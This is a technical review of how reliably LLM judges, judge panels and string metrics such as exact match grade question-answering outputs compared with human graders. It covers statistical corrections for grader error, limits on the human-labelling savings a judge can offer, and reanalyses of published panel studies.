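When judges in Panel A err, either one errs alone and the others outvote it, or all of them err together. In Panel B, the judges mostly err in pairs, and two wrong votes out of three make the verdict wrong. Panel B's verdict is therefore wrong more often than any of its individual judges, even though they never all fail on the same answer. The correlation between pairs of judges cannot distinguish these two patterns.

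A low effective number is still a sign that extra judges will add little, but to estimate the majority's accuracy, an evaluator has to count its errors on answers that people have graded. The effective number also depends on what the evaluator wants from the panel. Li and colleagues construct a four-judge example in which the squared error of the panel's averaged votes rises by 25% even though a measure of its diversity rises by 14%.

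### From verdicts to a benchmark score

A benchmark score adds up many verdicts, so false acceptances and false rejections partly offset each other. Let $\theta$ be the model's true accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The grader can be a single judge or a panel's majority verdict. The expected score is

$$S = \theta t + (1-\theta) f$$

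Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions, and the grader accepts 90% of its correct answers and 5% of its wrong ones. The reported score is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 64.5%. False rejections lower the score by 7 points, and false acceptances raise it by only 1.5. Grading more answers would not remove this 5.5-point error, because it is systematic.

The direction of the grader's bias depends on the model's accuracy. At these error rates, the errors cancel out for a model that is right one third of the time. The grader scores weaker models too high and stronger ones too low, so a true gap of 10 points between two models shrinks to 8.5.

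A vote helps if the judges' mistakes are independent. A majority of five independent judges with these rates would accept 99.1% of correct answers and 0.1% of wrong ones, for a score of 69.4%. If the judges all reject the same correct answers, the score stays near 64.5%.

Evaluators can also correct the score directly. Solving the equation for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{S - f}{t - f} = \frac{0.645 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.70$$

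This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The rates $t$ and $f$ come from a random sample of answers that people also grade. Suppose people grade 200 answers and find 140 correct and 60 wrong. If the automatic grader accepted 126 of the 140 correct answers and 3 of the 60 wrong ones, then $t$ is 90% and $f$ is 5%.

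The denominator, $t - f$, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. When J is small, the division magnifies every error in the other quantities. Dividing by 0.85 increases an error by only about 18%, but dividing by 0.1 multiplies it by ten.

### When the grader treats two models differently

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for every model, the scores may be wrong but the ranking is right, apart from sampling noise. The ranking can change if judges reject one model's style more often. In the invented example below, the judges reject more of Model Y's correct answers, perhaps because Model Y adds many qualifications to them.

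| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 72% | 75% |
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 82% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5% | 5% |
| Reported score | 66.2% | 62.8% |
| Corrected with Model X's rates | 72.0% | 67.9% |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 72.0% | 75.0% |

Model Y is 3 points better than Model X but appears more than 3 points worse. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on Model X widens the false gap to about 4 points. Voting would not fix the ranking if most judges disliked the same style.

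Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an extreme case with real models in which correcting the judge's scores made a wrong conclusion much worse. On the biology questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared rates put it 33 points behind, and the 95% interval, from 19 to 49 points behind, did not include the actual difference.

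The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The judges in this study were much weaker than the grader in the invented examples, so their results show how badly the method can fail, not how badly it usually fails. But using shared rates also gave a misleading result on the mathematics questions, where the judge was better and the two models were nearly tied.

A panel of judges can agree with people on most answers and still rank models incorrectly. SciEGQA's panel had 92% agreement with people, so each model's score could be off by up to 8 points in either direction. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that, without further information, the ranking of two models is then certain only if their true scores differ by more than 16 points. This is a worst case, but leading models often differ by only a few points.

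Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can completely reverse a ranking. This can happen when the judge grades two-option questions by its own answers, and every model under test gets everything right that the judge does, plus some questions that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks each of those extra correct answers wrong, so the best model gets the lowest score. A reliable reference prevents this if the judge follows it.

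### Valid intervals

The correction itself is uncertain, because $t$ and $f$ come from a limited sample. A valid interval has to allow for the sampling of both the benchmark answers and the human-graded ones. For the Rogan–Gladen estimator, Lee, Zeng and colleagues start from the variance

$$\frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{S(1-S)}{n} + \frac{\theta^2\, t(1-t)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

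Here $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of answers that people marked correct and wrong. The calculation then includes small adjustments that matter mainly for small samples. Because the interval depends on $m_1$ and $m_0$ separately, evaluators can often narrow it by having people grade more of the kind of answer that contributes most of the uncertainty.

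Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that does not need $t$ and $f$. It measures the average gap between human and automatic verdicts on the same sample and adds that gap to the score. In the sample of 200, people accepted 140 answers and the grader accepted 129, a gap of 5.5 points. Adding this to 64.5% again gives 70%. A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts the weight given to the automatic verdicts, so a poor judge has little influence.

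The table applies these methods to the running example, with 200 human-graded answers and another 1,000 that only the judge graded. The 95% intervals use standard large-sample formulas.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score, uncorrected | 64.5% | ± 3.0 points |
| Human grades only | 70% | ± 6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 70% | ± 5.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 70% | ± 5.0 points |
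| PPI++ | 70% | ± 4.3 points |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest interval, 61.5% to 67.5%, but that interval does not contain the true value. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the order seen here among the corrected methods holds generally in large samples, with PPI++ the most precise and Rogan–Gladen the least.

They also tested the methods on human votes about which of two chatbots had given the better response. They used the votes for a tenth of the comparisons, or 40 to 50 per pair of chatbots, and repeated the random split 1,000 times. Intervals from PPI++ contained the true result about as often as intended and were 27 to 30 points wide. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it but were almost useless at 76 to 96 points wide. For some pairs, the uncorrected interval never contained it. The judges were poor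 at this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so the differences should be much smaller for short answers with a clear reference.

Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which can become biased when the human-graded sample and the benchmark contain different shares of correct answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased in that case, as long as $t$ and $f$ are the same in both. An evaluator could therefore reuse human grades of an older, weaker model's answers, but only if $t$ and $f$ are the same for both models, and Fiedler's results show that this needs checking.

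Fiedler recommends reporting $t$, $f$ and J with intervals, and stating whether the models share one human-graded sample. Comparisons should also include the difference in J between the models. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, it is a strong warning against using shared rates, though an interval that includes zero does not prove that sharing is safe. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's error rates into the estimate from the start, and an extension allows those rates to vary between kinds of output.

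### How much human labelling a judge can save

Every correction needs some human grading, so a judge is useful to the extent that it reduces the amount needed. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on this reduction for unbiased methods that grade a random sample of answers. Let $R$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, an estimate from $n$ human grades can be at most as precise as one from $n/(1-R^2)$ human grades alone.

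They then show that this factor cannot exceed 2 if the judge's rate of agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's accuracy. For a model that is right 90% of the time, a judge that agrees with people on 50% to 90% of the answers can at best halve the human labelling.

The grader from the running example shows why strong models are harder to evaluate. Its rates are the same in both columns.

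| | Model right 70% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with people | 91.5% | 90.3% |
| Largest possible saving factor | 2.96 | 1.39 |
| Human grades needed to match 1,000 used alone | 337 | 719 |

Only 5% of the stronger model's answers are wrong, but the judge mistakenly rejects another 9.5%. Two thirds of its rejections are therefore false, and people have to grade many answers to measure that share.

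In experiments with models from 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible saving was usually below a factor of two. Among yes-or-no judges, the exception was leading models judging the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Those judges are now outdated, but the proof does not depend on any particular model. It also applies to panels and to human crowdworkers if their majority verdict is treated as the judge's verdict.

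The limit of two does not hold when judging is much easier than answering. This is often the case for free-form answers with a reference, because comparing two short texts takes less skill than finding the answer in a scientific paper. On SciEGQA, for example, the panel's agreement rate with people was higher than GPT-5.2's score of about 85%. But as models approach the top of a benchmark, their accuracy can exceed the judge's agreement rate, and then the limit applies.

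## How often string metrics disagree with human graders

In most experiments that compare string metrics with human graders, the metrics accept few wrong answers but reject many correct ones, especially when the answers are long. How often the metrics and graders disagree depends on how the models write, how complete the reference answers are and what the graders count as correct.

### The first tests on language models

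*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo et al., 2023) tested 12 systems on 301 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. Two annotators judged each answer without seeing the reference answer and could search the web for evidence. A third settled their disagreements.

InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% on exact match when it received only the question, but the annotators accepted 71.4% of its answers. With 64 worked examples in its prompt, it scored 33.9% on exact match, and the annotators accepted 75.8%. This second setup ranked first of the 12 systems by annotator acceptance but second worst by exact match. The rank correlation with the annotators' ordering of the systems was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for token F1.

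The annotators accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half of these meant the same as a reference but used different words. Another 21% answered questions that had several acceptable answers, some of them missing from the references, and 15% were more or less specific than the reference, such as a year instead of a full date. Ambiguous questions and wrong references accounted for 14%. Judges from that period, based on InstructGPT and GPT-4, accepted about 70% of the 493 answers, but they did little better than exact match when the question was ambiguous or the reference was wrong.

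*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced EVOUNA, a much larger set of human-labelled answers from five systems to almost 5,000 questions. The questions come from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. The annotators removed questions whose answers change over time but kept references that were factually wrong, so the labels record whether an answer agrees with the reference rather than whether it is true. For example, the reference for whether Star Wars was first a book or a movie is "film", although the book came out first.

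Wang and colleagues scored the oldest system, FiD, by exact match and the other four by containment match. On Natural Questions, these string tests rejected 20% of the correct answers and accepted 4% of the wrong ones. GPT-3.5 as a judge also rejected 20% of the correct answers, but accepted 12% of the wrong ones. It did particularly badly on long answers from Bing Chat.

String matching made every system's score 7 to 17 points too low but hardly changed their order. On TriviaQA, all five systems kept their places because each lost about 8 points. On Natural Questions, only FiD and ChatGPT swapped places. Wang and colleagues concluded that string matching was unsuitable for evaluating these systems, partly because it changed their ranking, but their TriviaQA results don't support that reason.

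### A retest with newer graders

Feng and colleagues tested newer judges on EVOUNA against a new set of human labels. They drew 998 answers, one per question, in nearly equal numbers from each dataset and system. EVOUNA's annotators had marked half of them correct and half incorrect. Feng and colleagues recorded every grader's scores before their own two annotators looked up the facts for 400 of the answers. A third annotator settled 44 disagreements. In the end, the annotators labeled 272 answers correct, 112 incorrect and 16 either non-answers or impossible to decide.

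The 400 answers consist of all 167 on which FactForm, the study's own grader, disagreed with at least one of three language-model judges, plus 233 drawn at random from the other 831. Each of the 233 counts about 3.6 times (831/233) so that the disputed answers don't dominate the results.

The study compares eight existing graders. Three are string metrics and three are judges that see only the question, the references and the answer. The other two are small models trained to recognise equivalent answers:

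- BEM, from *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (2022), is a version of the language model BERT trained on human judgements of whether two answers to a question are equivalent.
- *PEDANTS* (2024) uses simple classifiers that take account of the type of question, such as "who" or "when", and of seven rules for what makes an answer correct. Its own tests found it weak on dates and on answers with irrelevant information.

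Some graders give partial credit, so the study measures errors by average score. Let $s_i$ be the score of answer $i$, from 0 to 1, and $w_i$ its sampling weight. With $C$ for the answers that people marked correct and $W$ for those they marked wrong,

$$\text{false-rejection error} = \frac{\sum_{i \in C} w_i (1 - s_i)}{\sum_{i \in C} w_i}, \qquad \text{false-acceptance error} = \frac{\sum_{i \in W} w_i s_i}{\sum_{i \in W} w_i}$$

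For a grader that gives only 0 or 1, these are the usual false rejection and false acceptance rates. Balanced error is their average.

| Grader | False-rejection error | False-acceptance error | Balanced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.416 |
| Token F1 | 0.666 | 0.069 | 0.368 |
| Containment match | 0.284 | 0.058 | 0.171 |
| BEM | 0.153 | 0.395 | 0.274 |
| PEDANTS | 0.164 | 0.318 | 0.241 |
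| Judge, five-point scale | 0.161 | 0.071 | 0.116 |
| Judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 | 0.116 |
| Judge, correct or incorrect | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.112 |
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.077 |

Exact match rejected 82% of the correct answers, largely because most of the systems wrote full sentences. Containment match avoids that problem and had a false-rejection error about a third as high. BEM and PEDANTS accepted most correct answers but also gave wrong answers a lot of credit. The yes-or-no judge had a lower error than containment match on both correct and wrong answers.

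These figures overstate how many correct answers a reference-based grader would reject across all of EVOUNA. The original annotators marked only about 22% of the full dataset incorrect, compared with half of this sample. The sample therefore contains a larger share of correct answers that are missing from the references than the full dataset does. All eight graders graded the same answers, though, so the comparison between them is fair.

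### Why judges repeat the references' gaps

By the earlier estimate, about 30% of the answers marked incorrect are true and about 4% of those marked correct are false. If those shares hold across the full dataset, about 7% of all answers are true but marked incorrect, and about 3% are false but marked correct. Average accuracy would be roughly 3 points higher than accuracy computed from the labels.

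A judge that sees only the references can recognise a new wording of a listed answer, but it has no evidence for a different answer that is also true. One question in the study asks where in Australia Dame Edna Everage, a comic character, comes from. The reference is "Moonee Ponds", a suburb of Melbourne, and a system answered "Melbourne". The fact-checking annotators accepted this, but the yes-or-no judge gave it 0.

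Feng and colleagues tested this explanation while developing FactForm. Their annotators found 26 answers to be true that EVOUNA's annotators had marked incorrect. Judges with only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Also during development, yes-or-no judging against the references produced 66 false rejections and 5 false acceptances in 624 answers. Most of the false rejections involved incomplete references.

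Adding more judges would not fill these gaps, but a panel can still help when the reference is adequate and one judge misreads the answer.

### Adding retrieved evidence

FactForm uses a Wikipedia note when an answer matches no reference. A language model writes up to three search queries from the question alone, the software collects about 4,000 characters of relevant passages, and the model summarises what they establish about the question. FactForm uses the same note for every answer to that question.

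The judge completes a form in a fixed order, and a program turns its choices into a score:

1. If the response contains no real answer, it scores 0. If it offers several candidates without choosing one, it scores 0.25.
2. If it matches a reference, or is more specific and consistent with one, it scores 1.
3. Otherwise, it scores 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it.
4. If the note doesn't settle the matter, an answer less specific than the references scores 0.85 and a partial answer scores 0.6. For a different answer, the judge relies on its own knowledge: 0.75 if it considers the answer correct, 0.5 if it is unsure and 0 if it considers the answer incorrect.
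5. If the answer also contains a false statement about the thing asked, the program multiplies the score by 0.25.

The judge also estimates the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer. This estimate makes up 10% of the final score and mainly helps to rank answers for which the judge took the same route through the form.

FactForm's balanced error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the yes-or-no judge, the best of the eight existing graders. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.019 to 0.050. The improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers, since FactForm accepted more wrong answers than the yes-or-no judge.

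Retrieved evidence explains only part of the improvement. Without the notes, FactForm's balanced error was 0.087, still well below 0.112, so much of the improvement came from the form and the judge's own knowledge. Giving the notes to the yes-or-no judge lowered its balanced error to 0.095.

FactForm's advantage also depends on the model it uses. All the language-model graders in the table used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.071 on the 285 answers that all of these graders scored, compared with about 0.050 for the three plain judges. These answers were less contested than the full set and the differences were within noise, but FactForm showed no sign of an advantage. It also cost about four times as much per answer as a plain judge.

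### How false rejections can reverse a comparison

One-sided errors can lower a score and also mislead developers who are deciding when to trust a model's answers. A model can output a probability that its answer is correct, and an application can discard answers whose probability falls below a threshold. Because these probabilities are often unreliable, developers may recalibrate them with a rule fitted to labelled answers. They usually pick the rule with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the label (1 for correct, 0 for wrong).

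In a pilot study, Feng and colleagues had two models answer questions from three datasets and state their confidence. They used exact-match labels to fit several rules and choose among them. On 141 new answers, the chosen rules seemed 0.239 Brier points better than the models' raw confidence under exact-match labels, but were 0.103 points worse under human labels (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166).

The reason is visible in the algebra. Let $p_{a,i}$ and $p_{b,i}$ be the confidence that rules $a$ and $b$ assign to answer $i$, and let $\Delta$ be the Brier score of rule $a$ minus that of rule $b$. If the metric's label $s_i$ replaces the human label $Y_i$, the difference changes by

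$$\Delta_s - \Delta_Y = -\frac{2}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_{a,i} - p_{b,i})(s_i - Y_i)$$

Exact match marked one correct answer in the pilot as wrong, so $s_i - Y_i = -1$. The recalibrated confidence for this answer was 0.72 and the raw confidence was 1.00. Before division by $n$, the grading error shifts the Brier score difference (recalibrated minus raw) by −2 × (−0.28) × (−1) = −0.56. This favours the recalibrated rule because a lower Brier score is better. With the correct label, the raw confidence would have had a perfect Brier score of 0 on this answer.

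In the pilot, exact match rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Every error therefore marked a correct answer wrong, which favoured whichever rule was less confident in that answer. If an application required confidence of at least 0.8, the chosen rules would have accepted 57 fewer correct answers per 100 answers than raw confidence, and only 8 fewer wrong ones.

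This small pilot provides the strongest evidence for a reversal. When Feng and colleagues repeated the procedure on 255 new questions, the chosen rule was only 0.017 points worse under human labels, and the interval for that difference included zero.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) compared seven ways of measuring a model's uncertainty, using both human and automatic labels. For Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, the method that ranked first under human labels ranked second on average under good graders, but between fourth and fifth on average under poor graders, which included exact match. It also surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation. Of the 61 that used automatic grading, only 14 checked it against human labels.

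### Answers taken from a passage

*LLM-as-a-Judge* (Ho, Boudin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether string metrics do better on extractive question answering, where the correct answer is usually a short excerpt from a passage given to the model. The study used eight models and four datasets. People graded 1,288 answers to 161 questions, after excluding questions with wrong reference answers. The table shows each grader's average correlation with the human verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement. The LLM judges date from 2024.

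| Grader | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.220 |
| Token F1, accepting scores from 0.5 | 0.404 |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.750 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B as judge | 0.847 |

Even short answers varied in form. One reference was "EPA" and the model wrote "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)", which scores 0 on exact match and 0.4 on token F1. The correlation between Qwen's grades and human grades was 0.899 on numbers but only 0.352 on occupations, partly because models listed more or fewer jobs than the reference and Qwen graded those answers more leniently than people did.

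The figure for exact match is probably too pessimistic. It leaves out Llama 3.1 70B because exact match rejected all of that model's human-graded answers, and a correlation with a constant is undefined. But on the full datasets, exact match accepted between 34% and 61% of its answers. A random sample of 161 questions would almost certainly have included some matches, so the human-graded questions probably came from those on which exact match had failed. Ho and colleagues do not mention this. It weakens their estimate of how badly exact match performs, though the high correlations for the judges show that the judges handled these difficult wordings well.

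*ListQA* (2026) reports a similar result for newer models on a different task. People graded 3,313 items from lists written by GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with them on 92.8% of the items, with a kappa of 0.793. This was closer agreement than ROUGE, another word-overlap metric, achieved with a cut-off score.

### When a string metric is enough

String metrics are free, repeatable and easy to inspect, and exact match rarely accepts a wrong answer. In the retest on EVOUNA, exact match had the lowest false-acceptance error of any grader, at 0.010. It also returns the same result on every run, while two runs of the same plain judge differed by about 0.02 on average.

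String matching often saves little money. Running one of the plain judges twice on all 998 answers cost about 80 cents. Price matters more when a method needs many comparisons. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) estimates confidence by comparing 16 answers in pairs, which takes 120 comparisons for each question. The paper also tested replacing the judge in these comparisons with a cut-off on token F1. AUROC, the probability that a correct answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, fell by at most 0.019 on HotpotQA, where answers are short names, and by up to 0.149 on MS MARCO, where answers are sentences.

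Shortening answers before applying exact match can bring its results closer to human grading. In *Multi-Layered Evaluation Using a Fusion of Metrics and LLMs as Judges*, Rahnamoun and Shamsfard (2025) used a small model to extract a short answer from each longer one in a sample from EVOUNA. Exact match's agreement with the human labels rose from 38% to 67% on Natural Questions and from 21% to 82% on TriviaQA. GPT-4o, given the full answers and the references, reached 84% and 96% agreement.

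Their results also support the cascade described earlier, in which judges see only the answers that string matching rejects. On the shortened answers, exact match and BLEU, another overlap metric, accepted 40% of the Natural Questions sample and 66% of the TriviaQA sample. At least 99% of those acceptances agreed with the human labels. String matching can still reject many answers that a judge would accept. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), which judged 171,228 answers, the judge accepted everything that exact match accepted, plus another 32% of the total.

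Another option is to improve the references. *Return of EM* (2024) expands the list of acceptable answers so that evaluators can keep using string matching. Kamalloo and colleagues also tested an older dataset whose references are regular expressions, which are patterns that can cover several wordings. Pattern matching ranked the systems in the same order as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT. But its scores were 9.9 points too low on average.

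String metrics are therefore most useful for comparing systems that give short answers in the same format, particularly names with few alternative forms. (Mathematical and scientific answers often need rule-based checkers instead.) The format has to stay fixed. In *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), changing only the answering instructions moved one model's average token F1 from 18.7% to 52.9%, which the authors attribute entirely to wordiness. A difference that large could easily hide a real improvement or create a false one. To estimate a model's accuracy, or to compare models that write differently, an LLM judge or human graders need to check the answers that the string metric rejects.

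## Whether a panel agrees with people better than one judge

A single judge can accept many of the correct answers that string metrics reject. In most published comparisons on questions with reference answers, a panel agrees with human graders better than its average member does, and about as well as its best member. Nearly all of these comparisons used judges from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

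### The first panel study

Verga and colleagues compared their panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 with human graders on five sets of answers. For three sets, the tested models answered from ten Wikipedia excerpts. For the other two, they ran their own searches as agents, because the questions require several lookups. Three professional annotators graded each answer in Natural Questions and the first HotpotQA set, and one graded each answer in the other sets. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each automatic grader and the human verdicts.

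| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | HotpotQA (agents) | Bamboogle (agents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers graded by people | 688 | 316 | 784 | 595 | 750 |
| Containment match | 0.651 | 0.827 | 0.662 | 0.773 | 0.762 |
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.827 | 0.846 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.886 | 0.885 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.849 | 0.898 |
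| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.896 |

On Natural Questions, the panel agreed with people far more than GPT-4 did, but most of that lead comes from the choice of models, since each of the panel's three small judges also beat GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 was not on the panel, so the effect of voting shows only when the panel is compared with its own members. The panel's agreement with people was higher than its members' average on every set, by 0.017 to 0.027. It was higher than the best member's on only two sets. Haiku did better than the panel on HotpotQA and Bamboogle, and Command R did better on the HotpotQA agent set.

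These margins are small. A difference in kappa can be converted into a number of answers by multiplying it by $(1-p_e)\,n$. If about half of the 688 Natural Questions answers are correct, chance agreement $p_e$ is about 0.5, and the panel's lead over Haiku is

$$0.014 \times 0.5 \times 688 \approx 5 \text{ answers}$$

The number would be smaller with a less even mix. Even if the panel had overruled Haiku on just five answers and been right every time, luck alone would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time ($2 \times 0.5^5$). The answers also aren't fully independent. For example, Bamboogle's 750 answers are six models' answers to the same 125 questions, so a confusing reference can cause the same grading error six times.

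Comparing the panel with its best member on each set is unfair to the panel, because an evaluator does not know in advance which judge will be best. Haiku was best on three sets and Command R on two. Averaged over the five sets, the panel's kappa was 0.861, almost the same as the 0.862 that picking the best judge for each set would have given, and only slightly higher than the 0.853 from using Haiku throughout.

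Even that slight advantage may come from an error in the published tables. When Verga and colleagues break down the HotpotQA agent set by tested model, Haiku's kappa is within 0.003 of Command R's for five of the six models and 0.026 lower for the other. Yet its overall kappa is 0.037 lower, a larger gap than for any single model. If the overall figure should be close to Command R's, Haiku's average rises to about 0.86, level with the panel's.

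The result for Mistral Large's answers on Bamboogle is also odd. Command R and Haiku each had a kappa of 0.936, but the panel had 0.872, which means it made about twice as many errors as either of them. A majority vote can do this only if GPT-3.5 made nearly every mistake that either of the other two judges made, and those two never made the same mistake. Either the judges really did err in pairs, as in the invented Panel B above, or this is another mistake in the tables.

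### Rewording the prompt

GPT-4 was the most capable judge in the study, so Verga and colleagues investigated why it did badly on Natural Questions. They suspected that it was using its own background knowledge when it only had to compare two answers. With bare instructions and no examples, its kappa was 0.518. Adding examples of graded answers raised this to 0.627, the figure in the table, but presenting the same examples as turns in a chat lowered it to 0.561. The best prompt, which described the task as just loose matching and told GPT-4 not to overthink it or worry about real-world facts, raised kappa to 0.725.

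The total change, 0.207, is about eight times what voting added over the average small judge. (It may be slightly flattering, since 0.725 is the best of six prompts that Verga and colleagues appear to have compared on the same answers.)

They also gave the best GPT-4 prompt to the other judges.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Prompt tuned for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.725 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.509 |
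| Command R | 0.734 | 0.687 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.757 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.699 |

With this prompt, GPT-4 and Haiku both beat the panel. Whether a panel beats a large judge can therefore depend on which prompt the evaluator uses. The standard prompt suited the panel better, partly because Verga and colleagues had chosen how many examples to include in it by measuring how well the judges, on average, agreed with a small set of human labels.

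The right-hand column also shows that voting limits the effect of one judge getting worse. GPT-3.5's kappa fell by 0.217, but the panel's fell by only 0.064, because Haiku and Command R could outvote GPT-3.5 when they agreed with each other. An evaluator using GPT-3.5 alone would have had a much worse grader and, without human labels, no easy way to notice.

### A second study, with 100 questions per dataset

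Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, used Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B both as judges and as the models being tested. They drew 100 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA questions tend to elicit common misconceptions and often need a sentence or more to answer. Three graduate students graded every answer, and the study treated their majority verdict as correct.

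The published results give kappa and the share of answers that people and the panel each accepted, which is enough to work out the panel's errors. People accepted 55 of Llama's 100 answers on TruthfulQA and the panel accepted 48, with a kappa of 0.78. Chance agreement is 0.55 × 0.48 + 0.45 × 0.52 = 0.498, so observed agreement is 0.498 + 0.78 × 0.502, or about 89%. That leaves 11 disagreements. Since the panel accepted seven fewer answers than people did, it must have made nine false rejections and two false acceptances. The table applies the same steps to all nine sets of answers.

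| Dataset and tested model | Accepted by people | Accepted by panel | False rejections | False acceptances | Panel's kappa | Best judge's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B | 60 | 58 | 6 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 | 46 | 42 | 9 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 70B | 55 | 48 | 9 | 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 63 | 63 | 2 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
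| TriviaQA, GPT-3.5 | 85 | 84 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 70B | 88 | 85 | 4 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| HotpotQA, Mistral 7B | 91 | 90 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 | 84 | 83 | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 70B | 96 | 95 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the panel's totals were within a point of the human totals in five cases out of six. Matching totals can hide errors. For Mistral's TriviaQA answers, for example, two false rejections cancelled out two false acceptances. But the panel misjudged only 13 of the 600 answers across these datasets.

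TruthfulQA was much harder for the panel, which made 35 errors in 300 answers. The panel seems to have been slightly too strict, since it scored all three models lower than people did on TruthfulQA and never scored a model higher than people did on any dataset. The largest gap between the panel's score and people's was seven points, on Llama's TruthfulQA answers, where the panel wrongly rejected nine answers and wrongly accepted two. That gap alone could be luck, because a split at least that uneven happens about 7% of the time when both kinds of error are equally likely.

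People found TruthfulQA harder to grade too. All three students agreed on 82% to 86% of its answers, compared with 93% to 99% on the other datasets. Their verdicts were yes or no, so each disagreement left one student in the minority, and the average student differed from the majority on about 5 TruthfulQA answers in 100. The panel differed from the majority on about 12. This comparison favours the students, because each student's vote helped form the majority, but the panel probably still fell short of a human grader on this dataset.

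The panel beat its best member in five of the nine cases, tied in two and lost in two. Each win or loss was a difference of only about one or two answers. Because so few answers were wrong, even differences this small change kappa a lot. On Llama's HotpotQA answers, one more disagreement would have lowered the panel's kappa from 0.88 to about 0.77.

Averaged over the nine cases, the panel's kappa was 0.86, compared with 0.83 for Mistral 7B, 0.81 for Llama and 0.76 for GPT-3.5. Badshah and Sajjad conclude that using several judges substantially improves agreement with people. That is a fair description of the gain over GPT-3.5, but it overstates the gain over Mistral. Few evaluators would have guessed, though, that Mistral would be the best single judge, since it was the smallest and another judge was ten times its size.

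Prompt wording mattered here too, because voting does not average out the effect of a bad prompt if every judge receives it. On Mistral's TruthfulQA answers, the panel's kappa was 0.79 with the main prompt, which asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. It fell to 0.66 when the prompt no longer asked for an explanation and to 0.73 when the prompt added a detailed definition of truth, but was again 0.79 when the prompt allowed only the words "True" or "False". With 100 answers, these drops amount to a few verdicts, but they are larger than the panel's lead over its best member under the main prompt.

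### Calling the third judge only when two disagree

A three-judge panel often doesn't need its third vote. *CLEV* (Consensus via Lightweight Efficient Voting; Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad, 2025) uses two judges first and adds a third only if they disagree. An earlier version of the method, *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), was modelled on the way a third expert settles disputes between two human annotators.

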